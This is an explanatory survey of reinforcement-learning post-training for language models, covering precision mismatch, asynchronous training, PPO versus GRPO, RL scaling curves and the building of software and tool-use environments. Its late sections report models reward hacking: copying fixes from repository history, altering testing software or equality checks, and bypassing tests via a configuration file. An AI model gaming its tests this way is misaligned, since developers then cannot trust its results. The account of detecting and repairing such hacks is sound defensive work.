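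Small errors matter because answers are long. Suppose the two programs' probabilities for each token differ by about 1%, at random. Over 10,000 tokens the errors partly cancel, but the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer still typically differ by a factor of nearly 3.

MiniMax had met the problem two months earlier, when its model's reward was not rising during training. The company traced the error to the model's output layer and switched that layer to 32-bit numbers. The correlation between the two programs' probabilities rose from about 0.9 to 0.99, and training began to work.

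Yao and colleagues instead proposed correcting the updates with capped weights, like those in IMPALA. Each weight is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the generator's, up to the cap. At least five open-source RL frameworks soon added this correction.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the rounding error itself by switching from BF16 to FP16. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range but is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format has a far smaller range but is more precise, and its next number after 1 is about 1.001. Pretraining benefits from the wider range, but by the time RL starts, the sizes of the numbers inside the model have mostly settled, so precision matters more. Switching formats takes a few lines of code and made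 the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

To compare fixes, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82–88% | Collapsed |
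| GRPO that drops answers with extreme ratios | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The ranges cover two software frameworks. The simplest algorithm in the table did best once the arithmetic was more precise, and under FP16 all the algorithms tested, including GSPO, performed almost equally well. In a further experiment that supports the diagnosis, training in BF16 also became stable when only the generator used 32-bit numbers, though generation then took nearly three times as long.

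This casts doubt on the idea that a series of algorithmic inventions drove progress, because several of them may have been treating the same rounding error. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but Qi and colleagues caution that its narrow range might cause problems in extremely large models. Developers who want rollouts to take less compute are instead moving to 8-bit generation, knowingly accepting a wider mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists the remedies they still need, including capped weights and a version of Routing Replay that copies the generator's choice of experts.

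### Training without waiting

Changing the precision doesn't help when the generator's parameters are out of date. Suppose sixteen processors each generate one answer, and fifteen finish in two minutes while the last takes ten. If training waits for all of them, the processors are busy for 40 of the 160 available processor-minutes, or 25% of the time. As answers got longer and models began using tools, these waits wasted more processor time.

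Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting. In systems such as AReaL and PipelineRL, as in IMPALA, generation continues while the trainer updates the model. The generators receive new parameters only from time to time, so the trainer works with older data. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) describes how methods that keep the hardware fully used leave the trainer with several kinds of off-policy data. A single long answer can contain text from more than one version of the policy.

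Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for each token:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

Here $q$ is the generator's probability, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the trainer's current probability, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the trainer's software would compute with the generator's older parameters. The numerical error stays roughly constant through a run, but the error from lag compounds, because a biased update moves the policy further from the generator, which makes the next update more biased.

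In one experiment, researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps, using rollouts from separate generators. One generator used 8-bit numbers, and another kept its original parameters throughout. The researchers tried capped importance weights and a newer method, score centering. The directions in the policy gradient average to zero when a model trains on its own rollouts, but not when another program generates them. Score centering subtracts the remaining average.

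| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit generator | Accuracy, outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training on its own up-to-date rollouts raised the model from 8.2% to 46.5%. Score centering fully fixed the numerical problem but did poorly with old data. Even together, the two corrections recovered only part of the performance lost by training on old data.

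Li and colleagues therefore recommend refreshing the generator when a few tokens begin to dominate the importance weights, which they measure by the effective sample size. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 20, the 100 tokens carry about as much information as 28 equally weighted ones. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting began to fail at the step where the effective sample size fell below half the number of tokens. Forty steps without a refresh is an extreme test on a tiny model, and real systems usually limit the delay. The result still supports limiting it, because using older data reduces idle time, but past a certain point a better correction formula doesn't help much.

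### When a critic is worth its cost

GRPO became popular partly because, unlike PPO, it needs no critic. In November 2026 the data company Scale AI compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*). The runs covered simulated control tasks, maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, and computer tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model performed by typing terminal commands.

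A critic makes each update less noisy, but its predictions are imperfect, so it can also push the average update slightly off course. Larger batches reduce noise and do nothing about that error. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update from $B$ rollouts points in the ideal direction as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the alignment of the average update, with 1 being perfect, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Take illustrative values of $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$ for PPO, and $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$ for GRPO:

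| Rollouts per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The language-model runs followed the same general pattern. In maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, but GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048. Wei and colleagues note that ScaleRL, a study of how RL improves with compute, found that training with larger batches improves performance more slowly at first but reaches a higher final level.

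PPO's critic reduced total compute only when the number of rollouts was small. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 on the terminal tasks, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

How GRPO compared with PPO also depended on how much PPO relied on its critic. GRPO overtook the PPO versions that relied heavily on the critic in 6 of 7 settings, but it beat the versions that relied on it less in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Similarly, DeepSeek had found that raising PPO's λ to 1, which reduces its reliance on the critic, nearly closed the gap with GRPO.

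GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. On a simulated pendulum, it overtook heavily critic-dependent PPO at a batch of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when they lasted 200. On a harder running task with 200 actions, lightly critic-dependent PPO was still ahead at 65,536. If language tasks behave the same way, critics could become useful again as rollouts grow longer and require more compute. The evidence is thin, since the terminal results come from one training run per setting and the two language tasks differ in much more than length. The critics also received reference answers in maths and the grading tests in the terminal tasks, which a developer may not always be able to provide.

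### Which fixes proved general

The most widely adopted of DAPO's ideas is filtering out questions whose answers all get the same score, probably because the problem it solves affects GRPO with any model or subject. MiniMax adopted the filter but replaced DAPO's clip. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, used both the filter and DAPO's looser clip, and found that the clip helped preserve entropy.

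Correcting for differences between the trainer's and the generator's probabilities has also become common. The documentation of verl, the open-source framework ByteDance used for DAPO, covers both numerical mismatch and stale data. Scale AI applied the same correction to both PPO and GRPO, ignoring any token whose probability under the trainer was less than half or more than five times its probability under the generator.

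How to average over tokens remains unsettled. MiniMax followed DAPO in weighting tokens equally, a change that had improved ByteDance's 20,000-token runs. Equal weighting gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens ten times the total influence of one with 100. When MiniMax extended the length limit from 40,000 tokens towards 80,000, wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones, their penalties accumulated near the end of the text, and the later parts of answers turned into gibberish. Equal weighting was one of the causes. MiniMax went back to partial per-answer averaging, stopped repetitive answers early and tightened its limits on updates.

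## Predicting what more training compute will buy, 2025 and 2026

Most of the comparisons behind these fixes used short training runs, and a method that leads after 4,000 GPU-hours can be behind after 40,000. This makes it hard to decide whether to pay for a run ten times longer. If cheap runs predicted the result of an expensive one, a company could choose its method and estimate the gain from the longer run before paying for it.

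Since about 2020, researchers have used scaling laws to predict how pretraining loss will fall with more compute. They train a series of small models, plot their loss against compute, and extend the resulting smooth curve to the budget they have in mind. With DeepMind's 2022 version, the Chinchilla law, they can also estimate how to divide that budget between a larger model and more text.

RL had no equivalent, partly because game scores don't always rise smoothly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20, so its score can jump while its skill improves steadily.

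Their remedy was to measure an agent in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute with which any model in the same family, whatever its size, reaches the same score. On that scale, results from several small video games, one-against-one Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task all fitted the same formula:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,b}} = \left(\frac{n_0}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{e_0}{E}\right)^{q}$$

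Here $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With unlimited interactions, the last term vanishes and only the model's size limits performance. The formula also gives the best model size for a given compute budget. In Dota 2, the best model size grew nearly sixfold when compute grew tenfold.

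Intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, so it can't be used to predict what score more compute will produce. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced it with a version of the Elo rating, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and allowed forecasts at up to 100 times the compute of the fitted runs. By then, researchers had also started forecasting the results of RL on language models.

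### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly at Meta and on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A single run took 100,000 of them. In most experiments they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000. Every 100 steps the model answered each of those 1,000 problems 16 times. After an early phase, which they left out of the fit, the average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

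$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

For example, a run with $R_0$ = 0.40, $A$ = 0.60, $B$ = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,000 GPU-hours would have a pass rate of 0.40 + 0.20/2, or 0.50, at 2,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate would rise to 0.40 + 0.20/1.1, or about 0.58, at 20,000 GPU-hours and to 0.598 at 200,000. The first tenfold increase adds about eight percentage points for 18,000 extra GPU-hours, while the second adds less than two for 180,000.

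Raising $B$ to 2 would bring the run to 0.598 by 20,000 GPU-hours, but the ceiling would still be 0.60. Changing the ceiling matters more in the long run, as a comparison with an invented second method shows. It has a ceiling of 0.65 but climbs more slowly, with its midpoint at 8,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, midpoint 2,000 | Ceiling 0.65, midpoint 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
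| 20,000 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| 200,000 | 0.598 | 0.640 |

A researcher who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the first method and score four points lower in a large run. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend choosing methods by their ceiling first, then by their efficiency.

### What raised the ceiling

ScaleRL is the name of the method they put together, almost entirely from other groups' fixes. It uses MiniMax's CISPO and 32-bit output layer, asynchronous generation, and a filter for questions whose answers all get the same score. Its fitted ceiling on the held-out problems was 0.61, higher than that of the DeepSeek, DAPO, MiniMax and Magistral (Mistral's reasoning model) recipes they compared it with. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised it further:

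| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per batch, 14,000-token answers) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 32,000-token answers | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Among the algorithmic choices, the loss function and numerical precision had the largest effects on the ceiling. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the ceiling substantially, and the 32-bit output layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The method of averaging over tokens, the scaling of advantages and the penalties for length mostly changed how quickly a run approached it. Khatri and colleagues list asynchronous training and the choice of problems under efficiency in their summary, but elsewhere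 report that both also affected the ceiling.

They then removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, spending 16,000 GPU-hours on each version. The ceilings all stayed within about 0.02 of each other, which is how much they estimate a ceiling could vary between repeated runs. Even reverting to DAPO's loss or to lower precision made little difference to the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model, though higher precision still helped Scout.

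This complicates the claim that each fix removed an obstacle, because taking out a fix that was indispensable here should have brought its obstacle back. A likely explanation is that the fixes overlap, since several of them limit the damage from the same mismatch between generator and trainer. They clearly mattered as a set, since the method that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while ScaleRL ran for 100,000.

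### How demanding were the forecasts?

The forecasts matched the later results closely. But each began when most of the improvement had already happened, as the published parameters imply:

| Run | Fitted up to | Forecast to | Share of total gain at the end of the fit | Share at the end of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
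| 2,048 rollouts per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |

In the longest run, the curve predicted an increase of at most three percentage points over the second 50,000 GPU-hours, with an error margin of two. A forecast of little or no change would also have been fairly accurate.

Knowing that the gains were ending was still useful. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice in pretraining, to the same first half of the run, and it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve put the ceiling at 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A company relying on the power law could have kept paying for more training after the gains had ended.

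A forecast that needs data from half of a run can help someone decide whether to finish the run, but not whether to start it. Choosing a method from much shorter runs is harder. The fitted curves show that after 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run had made about 70% of its gain, while the large-batch run, which ended higher, had made only about 15%. With so little of the curve to fit, the large-batch run's ceiling would be hard to estimate.

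### Dividing a fixed budget

ScaleRL's curve describes a run whose settings are already chosen. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues instead looked for the best way to divide a rollout budget among problems per batch, rollouts per problem and update steps. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of 1.6 million rollouts allows 3,200 steps at 16 rollouts per problem but only 100 steps at 512. Using more rollouts per problem therefore makes sense only when the budget still allows enough steps, which helps explain why the best number per problem rises with compute.

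The best group size also depended on difficulty. Cheng and colleagues called a problem easy if the starting model solved it 30% to 60% of the time, and hard if the model succeeded at most once in 16 tries. Larger groups found more of the rare correct answers to hard problems, but the best group size for average accuracy levelled off sooner on hard problems than on easy ones. This was because very large groups used much of the compute on problems the model still couldn't solve, when more frequent updates on the solvable ones helped average accuracy more.

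Larger groups also reduced interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. Some problems, even easy ones, ended training with a success rate near zero. With the same compute, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

On the easy set, changing the number of problems per batch moved the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the group size. On hard problems, the same changes moved it by 2.2% and 3.1%, too close to give a simple rule. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting the group size according to the compute budget, using the fewest problems per batch that keep training stable, and using the remaining compute for more training steps.

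Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from varying the group size between 8 and 32 in a fixed batch of 768 rollouts. The *IsoCompute* experiments covered groups of up to 2,048, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The best group size also depends on the training set. When Cheng and colleagues cut theirs from 6,000 problems to 500, the best size levelled off at 256 instead of 512, because the model began to overfit. A laboratory would have to repeat at least part of the search for a new model or set of problems. It might also have to count the compute used by learned verifiers, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out.

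### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and measured $L$, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong. It followed

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

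where $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is compute, $E(N)$ sets the overall level of the line, and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are fitted constants. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the errors by 0.79, so a model that gets 50% of problems wrong improves to 40%, and after another tenfold increase to 32%.

Larger models have a higher $k$ and so gain more from each increase, but the advantage levels off. If $N_0$ were 8 billion, a model with 8 billion parameters would have half of the maximum efficiency, one with 32 billion would have 80%, and one with 72 billion would have 90%. For the same amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model initially did better than the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its steps took less compute, so it could take more of them.

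Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted how efficiently the largest model would learn. Predicting a larger model's learning from smaller ones is closer to what a company needs than predicting the rest of a run from its first half. The same form of equation also fitted Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen, so a laboratory can't simply reuse constants fitted to another model family.

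The formula has no ceiling, so $L$ would approach zero with enough compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their own run and got the same implausible prediction. Both groups may be describing their data correctly, because the middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight. One pass through Tan's training problems, at 512 per step, takes about 100 steps, whereas the longest ScaleRL run took 7,400.

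Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training fixed, they could show the model each problem 25 times without a significant loss in performance, but 100 times caused overfitting. A run as long as DeepSeek's would go through GSM8K and MATH 22 times, just under the 25 repetitions that did no significant harm.

### Pretraining and RL in one formula

These studies start from finished base models, so they don't show whether additional compute should go to pretraining or to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using chess, because small chess models take little enough compute to train from scratch many times.

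Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, a chess version of a chain of thought. Finally, GRPO trained them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. Shen and colleagues fitted 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using models of four sizes, with

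$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the number of operations spent on RL. The first term, $f$, is the pass rate after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term contains $g$, the gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If $f$ is 0.50 and $g$ is 0.08, the model should solve 42% of the puzzles after 10¹⁹ operations and 50% after 10²⁰.

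Pretraining both raised the level a model reached with a given amount of RL and made further RL more productive. In the fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to $g$, and ten times as many parameters added about one point.

The experiment is a much cleaner test of the base-model explanation than DeepSeek's failures with small models, because the RL method stayed the same. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to estimate a ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47% depending on how much pretraining they had received. In ScaleRL, the best single algorithmic change raised the ceiling by nine points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the chess results strongly support the view that RL's success depended on the training that came before it.

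They don't imply that pretraining should take all the new compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best measured split rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A weak model wasted RL, but once it was good enough, more pretraining brought smaller and smaller gains. Using the formula across model sizes, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share rose from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-parameter one was. (This is for accuracy on a single try. For solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.)

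The exact percentages are uncertain because many splits near the best one gave almost the same predicted score, although the whole range shifted towards RL as budgets grew. Extending the formula far enough also produces this shift, since the floor on the loss limits its pretraining term while its RL term never levels off. Shen and colleagues kept their estimates within the range of compute they had tested and warned against reading the straight line as unlimited improvement.

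Predicting results for a larger model is harder than filling gaps between the tested sizes. When they left out all the runs of one size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was below two percentage points for the three smaller sizes and nearly five for the largest. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths, saving versions after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The later versions again reached higher scores and learned faster during RL. Because they used only one model size, they couldn't test whether the 20% to 28% range applies to language.

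### Beyond a fixed exam

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so all of these curves must eventually flatten. This may happen because the model has stopped learning or because few solvable problems remain. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger and better-trained models soon neared 100%, and their measured rate of improvement fell below that of weaker models. ScaleRL's ceiling is likewise specific to one model, problem set and answer length, so a laboratory that keeps adding harder problems changes what it is forecasting.

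The forecasts are also mostly about maths. Khatri and colleagues got smooth curves for maths and programming when they trained on both, but with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while scores on held-out problems kept rising. In Tan's experiments, maths training barely improved programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Their forecasts were more reliable for some training mixtures and subjects than for others. A smooth maths curve is therefore weak evidence that a larger run will produce a better general assistant.

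Public studies are also small. The longest ScaleRL run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on newer chips but with a far smaller model. The chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ operations for RL, about 700 times fewer than OpenAI Five used. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the same curves hold at those companies' budgets.

The companies describe their own training in similar terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims "smooth, predictable gains" from RL. Meta reports that accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, but says only that accuracy on a held-out test improved smoothly. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) likewise describes RL designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Straight lines could mean that these runs were still far from their ceilings. But Meta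 gives no compute figures, and a smooth curve plotted after a run doesn't show that the gains were predicted.

The published forecasts also could not have prompted the first large increases in RL compute. Khatri and colleagues mention a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3 and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, and all four models came out before their paper. The laboratories may have had private forecasts by then. OpenAI's 2024 graph of accuracy against RL compute suggests that it was at least plotting the quantities needed for such a forecast.

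## From exam questions to long tasks, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 strong models had little left to learn from school maths contests. Microsoft AI reported a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025 for MAI-Thinking-1, a model trained with RL and without copying other companies' models. A model trained with GRPO learns almost nothing from a question it nearly always gets right. Microsoft usually had its model attempt each question 128 times and kept only the questions it solved on 10% to 80% of attempts, so the model used up its questions as it improved.

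Microsoft's first remedy was to find more questions. It extracted them from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competition archives, bought others from vendors, and collected more than 5 million in maths and science, compared with the 7,500 training questions in MATH. But only about 550,000 of Microsoft's questions were in the most challenging portion. Exam questions, however good, also give a model no practice at finding a fault in a large program over a hundred steps. Developers need environments for that, in which the model can act, see what happens and try again.

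### One software task

In an invented example, a calendar library has a bug that makes it accept 29 February in every year. Microsoft would package this as a container image, which holds the project's code from just before the fix, with all the other software it needs already installed. The prompt describes the problem. The model has two tools, one that runs commands and returns their output, and one that replaces an exact piece of text in a file.

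The model might search for the function that checks dates, read it, change the leap-year condition and run the project's existing tests. After each action, the system adds the output to the model's context, and the model chooses its next action. The rollout ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, text or time.

A grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, which come from the original fix. Microsoft runs the project's tests with and without that fix. It keeps those that failed before the fix and passed after it, to check that the bug is gone, and those that passed both times, to check that nothing else has broken. If the model makes the function reject every 29 February, the new test for 2023 will pass, but an old test for 2024 will fail and the model will get no credit. The resulting advantage applies equally to every token the model wrote, including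 any it wrote while looking in the wrong file.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The system extracts only the model's code changes and tests them in a separate container, so nothing else left over from the rollout can affect the result.

### Where the tasks come from

Old software projects are a large source of such tasks. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and many pull requests include both a fix and tests for it. Microsoft started with 102 million:

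| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Accepted, small, with code, tests and a linked problem report | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent built a working container image | 2.08 million |
| Some tests failed before the fix and passed after it | 745,452 |
| Passed repeated checks in the training system | 265,617 |

About one pull request in 384 passed every stage of filtering. In the last stage, Microsoft tested each task with an empty answer, which had to fail, and the real fix, which had to pass. Yan and colleagues found that even SWE-bench Verified needed this check. Two of its tasks would have rewarded a model for changing nothing. The verdicts on 15 of its 500 reference solutions changed with the test conditions, 11 of them when the container had no outgoing network access.

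A task can pass these checks and still be unfair. Some problem reports contained little more than "fix things", so the model had to guess what the hidden tests required. Microsoft had an AI agent inspect the tasks and rewrite the poor descriptions without giving away the answer.

Microsoft also kept only pull requests that changed fewer than 15 files, so this source mostly provides small repairs. Longer projects need different environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 21 environments used in training, of which 15 involve building software, such as a C compiler or a chess engine, and six involve betting. Tests have also become longer. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 tasks that gives agents up to 10 hours. Experts estimate that the tasks would take a person up to 400 hours.

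Developers also pay people to write tasks. Microsoft bought competitive programming problems from vendors because problems in ordinary documents rarely come with thorough tests. It also used human-curated environments for tool use. Developers seldom publish what they pay, so it's hard to compare the cost of commissioning tasks with that of converting old code.

A company can also turn its own product into a training environment. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes further training a small coding model on spreadsheet work inside Excel. Microsoft says that, judging by user feedback, the resulting model is on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. The claim is based on live use of Microsoft's own product, not a controlled comparison.

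Models can also generate tasks. Microsoft's system takes a plain description of a service, such as travel booking, then writes the tools, fills a database with invented customers and flights, and creates requests whose solutions it can run. It produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. Some tasks include tools the model doesn't need, to discourage it from calling tools for no reason.

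The Chinese company Xiaomi relied heavily on generated tasks for a model it describes in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90,000 | Real | Real |
| Programming | 30,000 | Real | Generated |
| Web search | 150,000 | Real | Generated |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Generated | Generated |

Only 28% of the requests were real. Xiaomi makes a search task by starting with one person or thing, following a chain of related facts, and hiding some of the details. A longer chain makes a harder question, and the system already has the answer.

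Xiaomi says that adding more programming tasks kept improving its model. Its graph shows scores rising with the number of environments used in training, up to about 120,000. But compute rose too, so the graph doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new tasks and how much from more training. A clearer test would compare new tasks with repeats of old ones at the same compute.

How many environments a company needs also depends on how well skills transfer. Xiaomi reports that RL on programming tasks also improved maths and general reasoning. Microsoft found that training on its environment tasks neither helped nor harmed maths and science, although training on maths and science questions helped with software. If Microsoft's result is typical, each new kind of work will need its own supply of environments.

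### Scoring without an answer key

Developers can use hidden tests to check whether a date function works, but not whether a travel plan is sensible. For tasks like travel planning, they write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and have another language model judge the output against it. Microsoft's judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and Microsoft averages several passes to make the scores more reliable. It uses a program instead when a program can check the requirement, such as an answer of fewer than 10 words. Xiaomi also trains its model to build web pages, and a vision model grades each page from a video of it running.

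Adding such scores together can give a well-written but unsafe answer a good total. In one audit, Microsoft's reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. Microsoft now gives any unsafe answer the minimum reward, however well written it is.

For some other tasks it ranks the criteria. If only some of the rollouts in a group follow the instructions, style has no effect on the reward. If they all follow the instructions equally well, the better-written ones get a higher reward.

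Model graders have biases that training can amplify. Microsoft found that rubrics pushed its model towards longer answers with more formatting, so it penalised answers whose length fell outside a normal range for the prompt. For style, a scale of 0, 1 or 2 worked better than a finer scale or a rubric written for each prompt, and was harder for the model to exploit. These graders are still neural networks, so the risk of overoptimising against them remains.

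A proof is either right or wrong, but a simple program can't check one written in ordinary language. A third of Microsoft's maths and science questions began as proofs. Microsoft rewrote them as questions with a final answer, or dropped them if that was impossible, because marking proofs would have required a stronger AI judge.

### OpenAI at the 2025 Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI and had to agree on each score. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. Two days later Google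 DeepMind announced the same score, which the contest's coordinators had given.

Wei attributed the result to general-purpose RL and more test-time compute, not to a method designed for the Olympiad. He said progress on long proofs required going beyond easily verified rewards. Noam Brown, who also worked on the project, said the model could think for hours, whereas o1 had thought for seconds.

The announcement didn't explain what scored the proofs during training, how much RL compute the model used, or which base model it started from. A model probably did at least some of the grading, since people could hardly have marked enough proofs for a large RL run. The result is good evidence that RL could extend beyond questions with short answers, but without the missing details, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better reward and how much from a better base model or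 longer thinking.

### Fixes hidden in the project's history

Tasks taken from public projects can be gamed because their solutions are already published. Microsoft used a language model to monitor rollouts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The reviewers found that the policy sometimes searched the project's stored history for the real fix. Copying that fix would pass every hidden test, so training would reinforce the search.

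Microsoft kept the earlier history, because programmers have good reasons to consult it, but removed everything dated after the task's starting point. It also blocked or restricted internet access so that the model couldn't look up the fix online. This fits the proposed cycle, since a failure that appeared in training led to a specific repair, though the repair changed the environment rather than the algorithm.

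A deleted fix can't be copied, so this repair should last wherever Microsoft has applied it correctly. Preventing a model from tampering with the tests is harder. Microsoft restores any test files the model has changed and keeps the new tests hidden until grading, but a model can still alter the testing software or redefine when two values count as equal. Microsoft says these methods are not easy to prevent, and it keeps monitoring rollouts and strengthening its defences.

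Amazon had a similar problem when an earlier agent used a configuration file to bypass the tests. The system now leaves out such files when it extracts the model's changes. In another check, Yan and colleagues found that all six containers labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. The system now applies the label only when the block is in place.

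Repairs can also come too late if a model has already learned to cheat. Developers often fine-tune a new model on an old model's successful rollouts, and rollouts that succeeded by cheating can be counted among them. Microsoft therefore filters out rollouts that show signs of reward hacking before reusing the rest.

### What a long rollout costs

Suppose one attempt at a software problem takes 90 minutes and 200 turns, where each turn is an action followed by a response from the environment. Then 128 attempts at that problem would take a total of 192 hours of rollout time, and the tests might provide only 128 right-or-wrong results.

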